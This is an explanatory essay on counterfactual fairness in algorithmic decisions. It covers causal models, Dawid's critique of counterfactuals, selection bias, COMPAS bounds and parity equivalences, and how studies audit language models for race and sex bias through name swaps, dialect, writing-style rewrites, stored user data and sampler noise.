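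With a pass mark of 66, she would have passed on any of these views, so a college can answer the counterfactual without settling what group membership is. With a pass mark of 70, she would have failed if only the examiners' attitude counts and passed otherwise. A designer could run this check on real software by trying each reasonable list of features and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, more data about the student will not settle the counterfactual.

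Causal consistency can fail even when everyone agrees on the list. Replacing Harvard with Howard on a résumé changes the applicant's likely race, as does replacing Greg with Jamal, but employers may react quite differently to the two changes. The reply therefore allows approximate consistency, where the separate effects are nearly all close to their average. How close they must be depends partly on what we want the concept of race for. Mossé and the others consider it an open and largely empirical question whether any plausible alignment comes close across many settings.

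An approximation is also more useful to a researcher than to an applicant. If most ways of changing race lower the chance of a callback by about three percentage points, a researcher can reasonably report that race has an effect of about that size. But an applicant who wants to know whether she would have got the loan may be someone for whom different ways of changing race lead to different decisions.

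The size of a system also matters. In an experiment with a few thousand résumés, the names keep their usual associations. Mossé and the others accept that a sweeping policy change could alter the alignment. Lending software that decides for a whole country might do that, because access to credit affects where people live and what they own, and on a thick view these are part of race.

Even a consistent alignment does not determine which comparison is fair. Suppose a male and a female actor apply for the same job with the same résumé, both wearing skirts and make-up. Critics of such a study say it has not isolated gender, because clothes are part of gender and a skirt means something different on a man. In a single causal model, a researcher who kept the clothes the same would have to treat them as separate from gender. With two models, she can agree that clothes are part of gender and still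 keep them the same, on the grounds that employers should treat men in skirts as well as they treat women in skirts. That is a moral claim about employers, and someone who rejects it will want to compare the woman in a skirt with a man in a suit.

The disagreement in *Bostock* can take a similar form. A causal model could give gender four values: men who conform to the norms for their gender, men who don't, women who conform and women who don't. It could also count having a male partner as part of being a man who doesn't conform. Changing the sex of a man's partner is then a way of changing his gender, so firing him for having a male partner is gender discrimination. A causal model that gives gender two values and leaves out partners may give a different result. The choice between these models depends partly on the purpose of the law against sex discrimination.

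Hu's 2024 papers came before this reply and do not address it directly. Hu came closest to answering it in an argument made that year with Kohler-Hausmann about what people perceive when they perceive race. Had the Black man in their example about a prosecutor been white, he might still have had two earlier arrests, or he might have had none. Mossé and colleagues can represent both possibilities, so the example does not show that causal models cannot represent discrimination. It does give a reason to doubt causal consistency. Both imagined men are white, so "had he been white" has a single answer in this case only if the prosecutor would charge them the same way.

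## Whether evidence can fix the answer

Suppose a college and its critics agree on what "had she been in group 1" means for a student, and on which features change along with a student's group. The college still has to find out what would have happened to her. Data, even from a perfect experiment, are not enough to settle most counterfactuals about individuals.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

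Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, illustrates them with aspirin.

- Association: what share of the people who take aspirin recover? Observation answers this.
- Intervention: what share of patients would recover if we gave them aspirin? A randomised trial answers this.
- Counterfactual: Alice did not take aspirin. Would she have recovered if she had?

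Suppose a very large trial finds that 50% of people recover without aspirin and 80% recover with it. Aspirin might cure 30% of people and make no difference to the rest. Or it might cure 50% and prevent another 20% from recovering. Both accounts fit the trial, because each person either took aspirin or didn't. So if someone took aspirin and recovered, the chance that she would not have recovered without it lies between 37.5% (30 ÷ 80) and 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely, but it would not narrow that range.

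### Two coins

Sometimes the data rule out nothing. Let the attribute A and the background factor U be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let X be a feature on a person's file. In model 1, X = U. In model 2, X = A xor U, which is 1 if A and U differ and 0 otherwise.

| A | U | Model 1: X | Model 1: X had A been different | Model 2: X | Model 2: X had A been different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
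| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We cannot tell the two models apart by observation or experiment. Nobody observes U, and in both models a quarter of people have each combination of A and X. If an experimenter set everyone's A to 1, X would equal U in model 1 and the opposite of U in model 2. The opposite of a fair coin is also a fair coin, so half the people would have X = 1 in either model. Setting A to 0 gives the same result, and setting X has no effect on A.

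A predictor that outputs X satisfies demographic parity in both models, since half of each group gets a 1. It is counterfactually fair in model 1, because changing A would not have changed anyone's prediction, but not in model 2, where changing A would have reversed everyone's prediction.

The designer could switch to a predictor that outputs A xor X. This equals U in model 2, so the predictor is fair there, but in model 1 changing A flips the output for everyone. The only predictors that are fair in both models give every person the same chance of a 1. A designer who does not know which model is true therefore has to ignore the file to be certain of counterfactual fairness.

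A bank can run the software on any altered file, but it is hard to find out what the applicant's file would have contained.

### Models that agree on every experiment

De Lara gives a more realistic example of the same problem. In an imaginary randomised trial, patients receive different doses of a drug. Health at each dose follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and her health was 5, far below average. Three models fit all the observations and experiments but lead to different predictions of what her health would have been at dose 6.

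| Assumption about each patient | Alice's health at dose 6 |
|---|---|
| Keeps the same rank at both doses | 6.9 |
| Has the opposite rank at dose 6 | 12.6 |
| Has partly similar results at both doses (correlation 0.61) | About 8.0, give or take 0.8 |

If ranks reverse, about one patient in six would be worse off at dose 6 than at dose 4, even though the higher dose is better on average.

De Lara points out that the usual equations, which add a background term to an average, keep everyone's rank the same without the analyst deciding that they should. The equation for test scores does this too. It gives 60 + U in group 0 and 68 + U in group 1, so the student who scored 65 in group 0 would have scored 73 in group 1. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, 68 − U in group 1 would fit the same data and experiments, but it would give her a score of 63. With a pass mark of 70, she would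 have passed on the first equation and failed on the second. The claim that the college's pass mark is unfair to her depends on whether U is added or subtracted in group 1, which no experiment can check.

The scores are consistent even with the possibility that the ablest students in one group would have been the weakest in the other. Few people would believe that, but their reason would come from what they think ability is. It is also hard to believe that every student would have gained exactly eight points. De Lara proposes that analysts first fit the distributions that experiments can reveal, then openly choose how one person's outcomes under different values of a variable are related. Critics can then see the assumption, but it is not estimated from data and they are given no evidence for it. Park and colleagues likewise let the modeller decide how much the actual and supposed situations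 have in common, from nothing to everything.

### Dawid's objection

In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) thinks researchers should avoid relying on such assumptions. He objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test assumptions about it, although researchers' conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposes a principle called Jeffreys's Law, which says that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. The two coin models violate this principle because they fit the same evidence but disagree about whether a predictor is fair to anybody.

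Dawid also thinks most causal work can do without counterfactuals. A person with a headache who is deciding whether to take an aspirin needs only the probabilities of recovery with and without it. Dawid calls this "hypothetical forecasting" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) and distinguishes it from counterfactual reasoning. Only someone whose headache has gone after taking the aspirin, and who asks whether the aspirin was responsible, needs to know what would have happened without it. Dawid and Senn add, in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), that assuming a person has a definite outcome under each treatment makes sense only if the present state of the universe fully determines its future. Even then, we would know too little to predict more than probabilities.

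On this approach, a bank could still forecast who will repay a loan and what would happen if it changed its lending rule, but it would have to give up counterfactual fairness. An applicant who asks whether she was refused because of her race is in the same position as the person whose headache has gone. Dawid does not dismiss such questions, though. In the interview, he says, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

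### Replies to Dawid

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, argues that an untestable assumption is harmless if it has no practical consequences, and that if it does have consequences, we can use them to test it. For example, the claim that aspirin cured someone's last headache implies that she is more likely than average to benefit from it next time. Researchers can check this by following people through many headaches, provided the people do not change in the meantime.

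This is a good answer for headaches, but nobody can alternate between racial groups. The dilemma also overlooks that, in questions of fairness, a counterfactual can have practical consequences even when later evidence can't settle it. The college may have to change its decision depending on whether the student would have scored 73 or 63, but nobody will be able to tell which score was right from what happens to her afterwards.

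Pearl also defends untestable counterfactuals as steps towards answers that people can check. In a fairness specification, however, the counterfactual is the answer itself, so there is no later result to check.

In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), Shpitser and Pearl reply that researchers need a theory of counterfactuals to work out which ones data can settle and what further assumptions would settle the others. If a system is linear, data can settle all of them, which is how the student's 73 follows from her 65. But no trial can confirm that each student would keep her own U.

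Other statisticians accept part of Dawid's objection. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Dawid is right that claims about both of a person's potential outcomes together are metaphysical, but wrong to say the same about the distribution of each outcome separately, which an experiment can reveal. Richardson and Robins also keep potential outcomes, but in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) they criticise the common assumption that the background factors in different equations are independent. No experiment can test this assumption, and researchers use it to calculate effects that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could measure.

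Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise that keeps counterfactuals but gives up determinism. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome and some chance remains, then how chance fell in the actual situation is no evidence of how it would have fallen in a different one. In the coin example, suppose U does not correspond to anything real and X is pure chance. Had a person's A been different, X would have been 1 with probability one half, whatever its actual value. This answer differs from both model 1, which implies that X would have stayed the same, and model 2, which implies that it would have changed.

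Beckers's answer is definite, but we can use it only if we know that the model includes every cause. Beckers thinks we can know this mainly for systems we have built ourselves, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. A bank might know this about a model of its own software, but it could hardly know it about a model of an applicant's upbringing.

### People missing from the data

The coin example assumes that the data cover everybody. Real datasets usually cover only people who applied, enrolled or were arrested. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that this selection can make the usual models give wrong answers.

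Most causal models of fairness assume that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. This implies ignorability, meaning that if the people in one group had belonged to the other, they would on average have looked like the people actually in it. A randomised trial guarantees ignorability for a treatment. For the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used, ignorability implies that if the male applicants had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam, and their results would have looked like those of the women who actually applied. Fawkes and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the same claim about the 1950s, when many male applicants would not have gone to college had they been women.

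Suppose that in a population of 100 men and 100 women, half of each sex would score 60 on an exam and half would score 80, and sex has no effect on anyone's score. All the men apply to a law school, but the women who would score 60 are discouraged and do not apply. The applicants are 50 men who scored 60, 50 men who scored 80 and 50 women who scored 80. If the school fits a model with independent background factors to these applicants, the model will imply that a man who scored 60 would have scored 80 had he been a woman. In fact he would still have scored 60, and he would not have applied. Any decision rule that is fair according to the model must treat him like a woman who scored 80.

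Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can get the counterfactuals right only if ignorability still holds among the people in the dataset. It may hold if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise the effects of selection have to cancel exactly, an assumption that is hard to defend for law school applicants.

They show that no such model can be right for Adult, a popular dataset of people from 1994 American census data who met fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. Men were about 2.1 times as likely as women to be included. For the usual kind of model to be correct, every woman's chance of inclusion would have to be 2.1 times as high if she were a man. But a woman in the census who met the conditions was certain to be included, so her probability of inclusion as a man would have to be 2.1, and a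 probability can't exceed 1.

This argument assumes that sex is more or less random at birth. Fawkes and colleagues do not apply it to race, because a child's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Ignorability is therefore implausible for race even before any selection.

They also describe a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who manages to apply to law school despite it is probably exceptional, yet the usual model would treat an average applicant with the disability like an average applicant without it. Silva, who co-wrote the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise such a candidate. If the disability never raises anyone's score, a sensible predictor will rate her at least as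 highly as a candidate without the disability who has the same score.

Both points are correct. The predictor gives her credit for whatever disadvantage the disability seems to have caused her, judging by the applicants' scores. It gives her no credit for having applied when the disability stopped most people like her from applying.

### Bounds on recidivism scores

Data that cannot determine an answer may still rule out some, as the aspirin trial ruled out every value below 37.5% or above 62.5%. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies this idea to the COMPAS reoffending score in four steps.

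1. A search algorithm finds causal diagrams that fit the patterns in the data. The researchers then use background knowledge to exclude some of them, such as any in which sex affects age.
2. They represent each unobserved factor by a variable with a limited number of possible values. They prove that this does not restrict the answer. With four yes-or-no variables, for example, 17 values are enough.
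3. A program repeatedly draws equations and probabilities that could have produced the data, and calculates the effect of changing the protected attribute for each draw. It discards the first 2,000 draws and keeps the next 4,000.
4. The researchers report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A score above 5 out of 10 counted as high. The table gives the change in a woman's probability of a high score if she had been male, and the change in a person's probability if they had been over 30.

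| Actual person | Earlier charges | Current charge | Change in probability of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Two or fewer | Misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Woman | Two or fewer | Felony | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Woman | More than two | Misdemeanour | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Woman | More than two | Felony | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Under 30 | More than two | Misdemeanour | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Under 30 | More than two | Felony | 0.01 to 0.25 |

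Four of the six ranges exclude zero. If the diagrams are right, this is evidence that COMPAS is not counterfactually fair with respect to sex or age. Being male would have raised the risk of a high score for some women with few earlier charges and lowered it for some with many. But the ranges are too wide to use for correcting anyone's score, since the correction for a woman in the first row could be anywhere from 8 to 47 percentage points.

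The ranges are also less secure than the limits in the aspirin example. They leave out the most extreme 5% of draws, and how often the program draws a given set of equations depends partly on its starting probabilities. For the two coins, the share of people whose X would have changed could be anything from 0 to 1, and no data would favour one value over another, so any narrower range the program reported would reflect its starting probabilities.

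The result for race depends even more on the assumptions. Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score, yet the estimated counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero, solely because the diagram contains no causal path from race to the score. Under the diagram, the whole gap comes from unobserved factors linked to both, such as where people live. Someone who thinks race affects how often the police charge people would add an arrow from race to earlier charges, and then the effect might not be zero. The researchers warn that a different search algorithm could produce a different diagram. They also think the gap should count as unfair in any case, since software can infer where defendants live and use that to discriminate.

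### Whether demographic parity is enough

A bank can check demographic parity by comparing approval rates between groups, without any counterfactuals. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, the problem of evidence would disappear. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are equivalent and offer a proof in each direction.

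The first proof shows that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. Such a predictor relies on background factors, and if those factors are independent of the protected attribute, so are the predictions. Fawkes and colleagues had reached the same result independently. The result is correct given that assumption, but the assumption can fail when people are missing from the data. In the law school example, sex has no effect on anyone's score, so admitting every applicant with a score of 80 is counterfactually fair, but that rule admits all the women who applied and only half the men. The assumption can also fail if a cause of the attribute is not protected, as when a lender uses the race of an applicant's mother.

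The second proof starts with a predictor that satisfies parity. It treats the predictor's output as a background factor and defines a new predictor that outputs that factor. Since background factors do not change when the attribute changes, the new predictor is counterfactually fair. In the coin example, this means relabelling X as U, which adopts model 1. But if model 2 is true, changing the attribute would still have reversed everyone's X. Silva objects that the proof confuses a mathematical construction with a real cause.

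Rosenblatt and Witter show that every predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair in some causal model. They state that they are free to choose the model, and they acknowledge an earlier proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is specified. But an applicant wants to know whether the predictor is fair in the model that describes her life.

Silva's counterexample also works for the two groups of students. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with an average of 60 in group 0 and 68 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. A college ranks students by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's average. This satisfies parity, because the rankings have the same distribution in each group. A student in group 0 who scores 65 is at 0.5. In group 1 she would on average have been at 0.5 × ρ, where ρ is the correlation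 between the scores a student would get in the two groups. If ρ is 1, she would also have been at 0.5 in group 1 and the ranking is fair to her, but if ρ is −1, she would have been at −0.5. No experiment can reveal ρ. Silva accepts that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness if the equations give each student the same background term in both groups, but that amounts to assuming ρ is 1.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies conditions under which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a test that uses only observable data. The right test depends on why the protected attribute and the outcome are associated.

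| Source of the association | Equivalent test |
|---|---|
| The attribute affects how people record the outcome, as when the police miss more crimes by one group | Demographic parity |
| The attribute and the outcome both affect who is in the data | Equalised odds: among people with the same actual outcome, each group gets favourable predictions at the same rate |
| The attribute and the other features both affect who is in the data | Calibration: among people with the same prediction, each group has the same rate of actual outcomes |

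These equivalences require that nothing in the model causes the attribute. They also require the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once we know a person's attribute, only features the attribute does not affect help predict the outcome. Finally, they require faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel out exactly. Model 2 of the coin example violates faithfulness because A changes everyone's X, but the effect does not show up in the data.

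People usually defend faithfulness by saying that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence, which is reasonable for effects that nobody designed. But a designer who trains software to satisfy parity deliberately makes effects cancel, as the college does when it subtracts each group's average. Equal approval rates are therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness if the designer was aiming for them.

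## What attribute swaps in language models measure

A bank can run its software on any altered file. This is especially easy with a language model, which takes text and replies with text. Anyone can change "Mark" to "Maria" in a message, leave the other words alone and run the same model again. The question "What would the model have replied had the text said Maria?" is about as clear as a counterfactual can be, apart from a complication about randomness.

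Changing the name in Mark's message is easier than working out what he would have done if he had been a woman. He might have described his symptoms differently, asked another question or seen a doctor a week earlier. The edited message keeps what Mark wrote and changes only the name to a woman's.

### Three ways to edit a message

Suppose Mark writes this to a chatbot: "I'm Mark, 29. I've had a sharp pain low on my right side since last night and I feel sick. Should I go to hospital today?" An auditor who wants to know whether the chatbot treats women differently can edit its input in three ways.

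| Edit | What the chatbot receives | Counterfactual tested |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a name or word | "I'm Maria, 29. I've had a sharp pain low on my right side…" | Had the same message carried a woman's name |
| Rewrite the whole message | "Hi, I'm Maria, 29. Sorry if this is silly, but I think I've had a bit of a sharp pain…" | Had the message been in a style that the rewriter associates with women |
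| Change stored information | Mark's message without his name, and a stored note that the user is called Maria | Had the chatbot's record of the user been different |

Each edit lets us ask a definite question about the chatbot. Rewriting the whole message comes closest to testing what would have happened if Mark had been a woman. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) cites evidence that replacing single words misses much of the difference between how demographic groups write. But a full rewrite requires someone, usually another language model, to guess what the woman would have written, and nothing in Mark's message shows whether the guess is right.

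### Name swaps

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the résumé experiment with 14 language models in place of employers. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

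GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. After correction for the number of tests, seven favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and the other six showed no clear gap.

These gaps are averages. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Each of the six later models without a clear gap still gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3%. A model can therefore have an average gap of zero and still fail counterfactual fairness for many applicants.

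Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, looked for a similar effect in medicine. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and, for most configurations, 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight identities (four races and two sexes), which the prompt either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in the models' pain ratings was 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The results for opioids were less precise. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

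A model can pass such a test without judging patients well. For each of the six cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the same pain rating whoever the patient was. On the clinician's 50 cases, it chose the high opioid dose in at least 93% of responses, though the clinician chose the low dose every time. Another model gave the white male patient the high dose in only 6% of responses. The dose therefore depended far more on the model than on the patient's name.

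### Randomness in the answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then usually picks one at random. The same prompt can therefore get different replies, and a reply that changes after a name swap may not have changed because of the name. To account for this, Young and Matthews also measured how often the answer changed when the prompt stayed the same, which they call the noise floor. When names signalled identity, Ministral 3 14B changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0% of pairs of identical prompts and in 18.9% of pairs where the name differed. Taken alone, the second figure would greatly overstate the effect of the name.

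Sometimes the direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the writer's and the other person's gender (man or woman). Four models then judged whether the writer was to blame.

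GPT-5 mini's verdict changed in 10.7% of comparisons. But when the researchers reran a sample of 150 posts unchanged, only 90% to 93% of its verdicts matched its most common verdict for the post, so two runs of the same post would have disagreed roughly as often. The evidence that gender mattered is that 73% of the changes favoured women, while chance alone would have split them evenly. This shows an effect across thousands of posts, but not which verdicts depended on gender.

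Another approach is to hold the randomness fixed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats the sampler, the part of the program that picks each word, as an equation in a structural causal model, with the words' probabilities and random noise as inputs. The method keeps the noise from the original run and recalculates only the probabilities to find out what the model would have written after a change. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer suitable noise for an existing text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays the noise behind a piece of student writing to produce a similar piece that would earn a different mark.

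What this method assumes is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the chatbot advises going to hospital "today", "tomorrow" or "later", with these probabilities:

| Name in the message | Today | Tomorrow | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Maria | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Mark's answer was "tomorrow". Would it have been the same had the message said Maria? That depends on the sampler.

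- One kind of sampler lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and picks the word at that point. If the order is today, tomorrow, later, then "tomorrow" runs from 0.4 to 0.8 for Mark and from 0.2 to 0.6 for Maria. Half of the draws that gave Mark "tomorrow" would have given Maria "later".
- If the same sampler puts "tomorrow" first, that word runs from 0 to 0.4 for both names, and the answer would never have changed.
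- Chatzi and colleagues use a Gumbel-Max sampler, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. The answer would then have changed to "later" one time in six.

All three samplers produce the probabilities in the table, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them, however many there are. Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel-Max sampler because it keeps the two texts similar. Under this sampler, a new word can replace the original only if its probability has risen by a larger factor than the original word's, so "later" can replace "tomorrow" but "today" can't.

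An applicant's unobserved background raises the same difficulty, but with a chatbot an engineer can look up which sampler the program uses, so the counterfactual has a definite answer. That answer may still depend on the order of words in a list, which has nothing to do with how the chatbot treats women. An auditor can avoid choosing a sampler by comparing the probabilities directly. Maria is half as likely as Mark to be told "today".

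Reusing the same random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) is a rougher way to hold the noise fixed. Young and Matthews found that doing so made little or no difference for 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed. Gao and colleagues instead set the models to give their most probable answer every time. This removes most of the randomness but distorts the size of effects. For example, swapping a name could lower the chance of a "yes" from 95% to 55% without changing the answer, while a drop from 51% to 49% would reverse it.

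### Names, dialects and writing style

A name is one of several ways to indicate a user's race or sex to a model. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*: a name, an explicit statement of race and sex, an earlier conversation with a member of the demographic group, and, for race, African American Vernacular English. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and law to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

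In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users seemed to fare better by at least one cue and worse by at least one other. A researcher who used a single cue would have found a difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

Swapping a cue such as a name may have little or no effect because the model does not connect the cue with a group. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of explicit statements that the user was Black, but for only 8.6% to 35.6% of typically Black names, depending on the list of names. With rates this low, Rose's correction for résumé experiments could make the measured gap nearly three times as large, or larger still.

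That correction assumes that a cue affects answers only through perceived race, which is not true of OLMo 2. It never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger disparities in its answers than in those of the other two models. The model was responding to the wording itself. A Black user who writes in that dialect still gets the different answer, and an audit that swaps only names would miss it.

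*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) reports a similar effect of writing style. The study used GPT-4 to write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other avoided them. Readers judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the same task.

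The version with more of these features generally received plainer, less formal replies, most clearly for emails and job applications. When the researchers asked the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, the name made no significant difference. An audit based on sign-off names would therefore have missed the difference linked to writing style, although women who write in this style may receive less polished documents.

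The experiment still doesn't show what a particular man would have received had he been a woman. As a woman, he might have written just as bluntly, and plenty of men write "maybe". It is also unclear whether the different replies were unfair, because someone who writes "Let's compose an email together" may want a friendlier email than someone who writes "Compose an email". Van Koevering and Field found that the models' copying of the request's style explained only part of the difference.

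### Rewriting a text twice

A rewriter often makes changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies how a reward model's score depends on a single attribute of a response, such as length or a positive tone. Reward models score a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. Comparing long responses with short ones is unreliable, because long responses may also be more careful or more accurate. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite a response and change only the attribute is better, but GPT-4o also corrects spelling mistakes.

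Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. They tested it on film reviews, with the attribute "starts with a vowel", which should not affect a review's score. They deliberately added spelling mistakes to the reviews that started with a vowel. One review had these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Spelling mistakes | Score |
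|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the second rewrite with the first gives the correct answer, zero, because neither contains mistakes. Across all the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many mistakes the researchers added. When they applied the method to widely used reward models, the apparent preference for long responses shrank so much that they think it may be mainly an artefact of simpler comparisons.

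Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute. Correcting spelling plausibly satisfies the first assumption, since GPT-4o does it both when adding the attribute and when removing it.

Comparing two rewrites is less likely to cancel rewriting errors when a message is rewritten as a woman's or a man's. Van Koevering and Field compared two such rewrites, and the version with women's features contained at least seven times as many politeness markers as the other, although these markers were not on their list of features. A second rewrite would not cancel this difference, because politeness increases when a message is rewritten as a woman's and decreases when it is rewritten as a man's. The difference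 is an error only if politeness is not part of writing as a woman would. That depends on what sex includes, a long-standing disagreement that no rewriting procedure can settle.

### Stored user information

Many chatbots keep notes about their users, so a user's name can affect a reply even when the message doesn't include it. OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) drew attention to this effect. Most earlier research was about how models treat people they assess, such as job applicants, but people may use chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

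Changing a stored name from Mark to Maria is as well defined as changing it in the message. But real accounts hold more than a name, and different kinds of stored information have different effects. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a user profile from memories that the system retrieves from earlier conversations. When personal details were irrelevant to the question, adding a profile lowered the answer-quality score by 2.05 points, while adding memories lowered it by 0.01. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile significantly changed performance on questions about emotions in 11 of 15 models. That result compares a profile with no profile, so it does not by itself show how replacing Mark's profile with Maria's would change performance.

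Tests on blank accounts can also be a poor guide to what users see. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 people to put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts. When the question was which companies to consider, the models recommended Tesla in 93% of answers without any user history, but in only 35% of answers to real users. If Mark had been a woman, years of her conversations might have been different too, but changing one line in the record leaves them as Mark wrote them.

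### When the answer should change

An auditor takes a message in which Mark reports pain low on his right side and changes the patient to Maria. A good doctor would ask Maria whether she might be pregnant, because an ectopic pregnancy can cause the same pain and can kill her. The swap has therefore changed a medically relevant fact. If the auditor counts every changed answer as bias, a chatbot that asks Maria this question would be marked down, while one that sends both patients the same reply without the question would pass and put Maria in danger.

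Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing questions where sex and race should not matter. Tonneau and colleagues kept only such health questions. One of the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote involved sickle cell disease, which is much more common in people of African descent. But once the diagnosis is known, race is no reason to treat the pain differently. Leaving the case out also did not change their conclusions.

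Swaps can also change less obvious facts, such as whether a couple is gay or straight. In one of the posts that Sharma and colleagues used, a man refuses to move near his partner's university. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. That swap changed the couple's sexual orientation, much as changing an employee's sex in *Bostock* changed his. Each post has four versions, including some in which the writer is a woman. In those, changing a boyfriend to a girlfriend turns a straight couple into a gay one. Across all the posts, the other person's gender had much the same effect whether the writer was a man or a woman, so sexual orientation is unlikely to explain the overall result, though it may explain some individual verdicts.

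Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied questions where treating groups alike is a mistake in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. In one, a clothes shop bans headwear at work, and the model has to say which item the shop may forbid an interviewee to wear. American law generally requires the shop to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap. They also found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models by ignoring group differences.

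They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half of the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them alike. Two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness, summarise the results. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero.

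Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it when given this instruction. Half of the sets rest on facts, such as what the law says, and half on value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A low score on the sets that rest on value judgements may reflect a disagreement about values.

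These models may have learned the relevant differences without using them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. A prompt that separated these two steps improved results across ten models and four sets of questions. Such a prompt might help the chatbot with Maria, because the chatbot would first have to consider whether her sex affects the possible causes of her pain.

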